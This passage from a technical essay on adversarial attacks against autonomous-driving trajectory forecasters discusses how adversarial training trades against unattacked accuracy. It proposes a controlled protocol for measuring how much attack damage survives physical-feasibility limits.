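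However, the advantage is almost entirely in accuracy without an attack. Opt-init adds only 0.12 m to the unattacked error after training against the search attack, and 0.16 m after training against Opt-init itself. Both versions have become insensitive to the attacks, but training on the unrealistic paths raised the unattacked error by 47%, compared with 30% for the feasible ones. A plausible reason for the larger increase is that impossible histories made speed and heading unreliable, so the forecaster learned to ignore real information about them.

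Even the better defence, training against Opt-init, reduces average error only if more than about 39% of histories are under attack. For training against the search attack, the threshold is 60%. Defending against rare attacks might still be worthwhile if they cause crashes, but that can't be determined from average forecast error.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of realism either, because opt-init is also a stronger attack than search. A third version trained against search* would have been useful. Each result seems to come from a single training run, and *STEP* found that some forecasters' results vary widely when the models are retrained on different splits of the data.

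Cao and colleagues also used their method to generate extra training data, shifting vehicles in random directions rather than in the directions that most worsened the forecast. Training on this data reduced AgentFormer's ADE without an attack from 1.83 to 1.69 m, so feasible altered paths can improve ordinary accuracy when training does not concentrate on the most misleading ones.

### A comparison that changes only the limits

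A fair test of overstatement should use the same forecaster, scenes, loss and search method throughout. The simplest way is to perturb control inputs in every condition. Removing all limits on them then gives the unrestricted attack. The tester can then add the limits one group at a time:

1. only a deviation bound
2. limits on acceleration and braking
3. limits on curvature, steering rate and tyre grip
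4. a future path that completes the original manoeuvre.

Each condition permits only paths that the previous one also permits, so the true worst-case error cannot increase down the list. If the measured error does increase, the earlier search missed a more damaging path. The tester can prevent this by working backwards, starting each looser search from the most damaging path found under the stricter limits and keeping that path unless the search finds a worse one. The strictest search has no such starting point, so it should start from several random paths as well as from feasible versions of the unrestricted results.

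Displacement needs a hard bound that is the same in every condition. A penalty that discourages movement inside the bound would repeat the problem of the left-turn experiment, where one attack moved positions by 0.84 m and another by 0.15 m. Running the test at several bounds, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 m, gives a curve for each set of limits, so the tester can compare errors at equal displacement even if an attack does not use its full bound. It is better to fix these bounds in advance than to follow Li and colleagues, who took theirs from one of the competing attacks.

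Equal search effort is harder to define. For a forecaster that assumes the current speed continues, with positions sampled at 10 Hz, moving the last position by 1 m changes the average error over 12 steps by 7.5 m. Changing one acceleration by 1 m/s² changes it by less than 0.2 m. A step size that suits positions may therefore be useless for control inputs, and any position-based attack added to the comparison needs its own tuning. The tester should give every attack the same number of forecaster evaluations, then double that number and check that the errors hardly change.

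It is safer to measure an attack's budget by counting queries than by counting rounds. Li and colleagues describe a budget of 1,000 queries per scene, but their algorithm allows 1,000 rounds, and each round needs at least two queries. One of their examples used 2,007 queries.

The baseline should be a history that has gone through the same extraction, rebuilding and smoothing with no perturbation. If $E_0$ is its error, the share of the damage that survives the physical limits is

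$$R = \frac{E_{\text{feasible}} - E_0}{E_{\text{loose}} - E_0}.$$

With the unaltered tracks as the baseline, the left-turn experiment gives 23% for control changes and 3% once the future constraint is added. For AgentFormer with a map, *AdvDO*'s results, relative to the original search attack, give 10% for search*, 78% for Opt-end and 306% for Opt-init. A value above 100% means that some feasible paths are not among the loose ones or that at least one search missed the worst case.

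Random feasible perturbations of the same size are a useful second baseline because they show how much of the damage requires a deliberate search. The comparison should also pair results scene by scene and report moving and waiting cars separately. The roughly 1,000 trajectories in L-GAP come from 16 drivers, and trajectories from the same driver are not independent, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole drivers.
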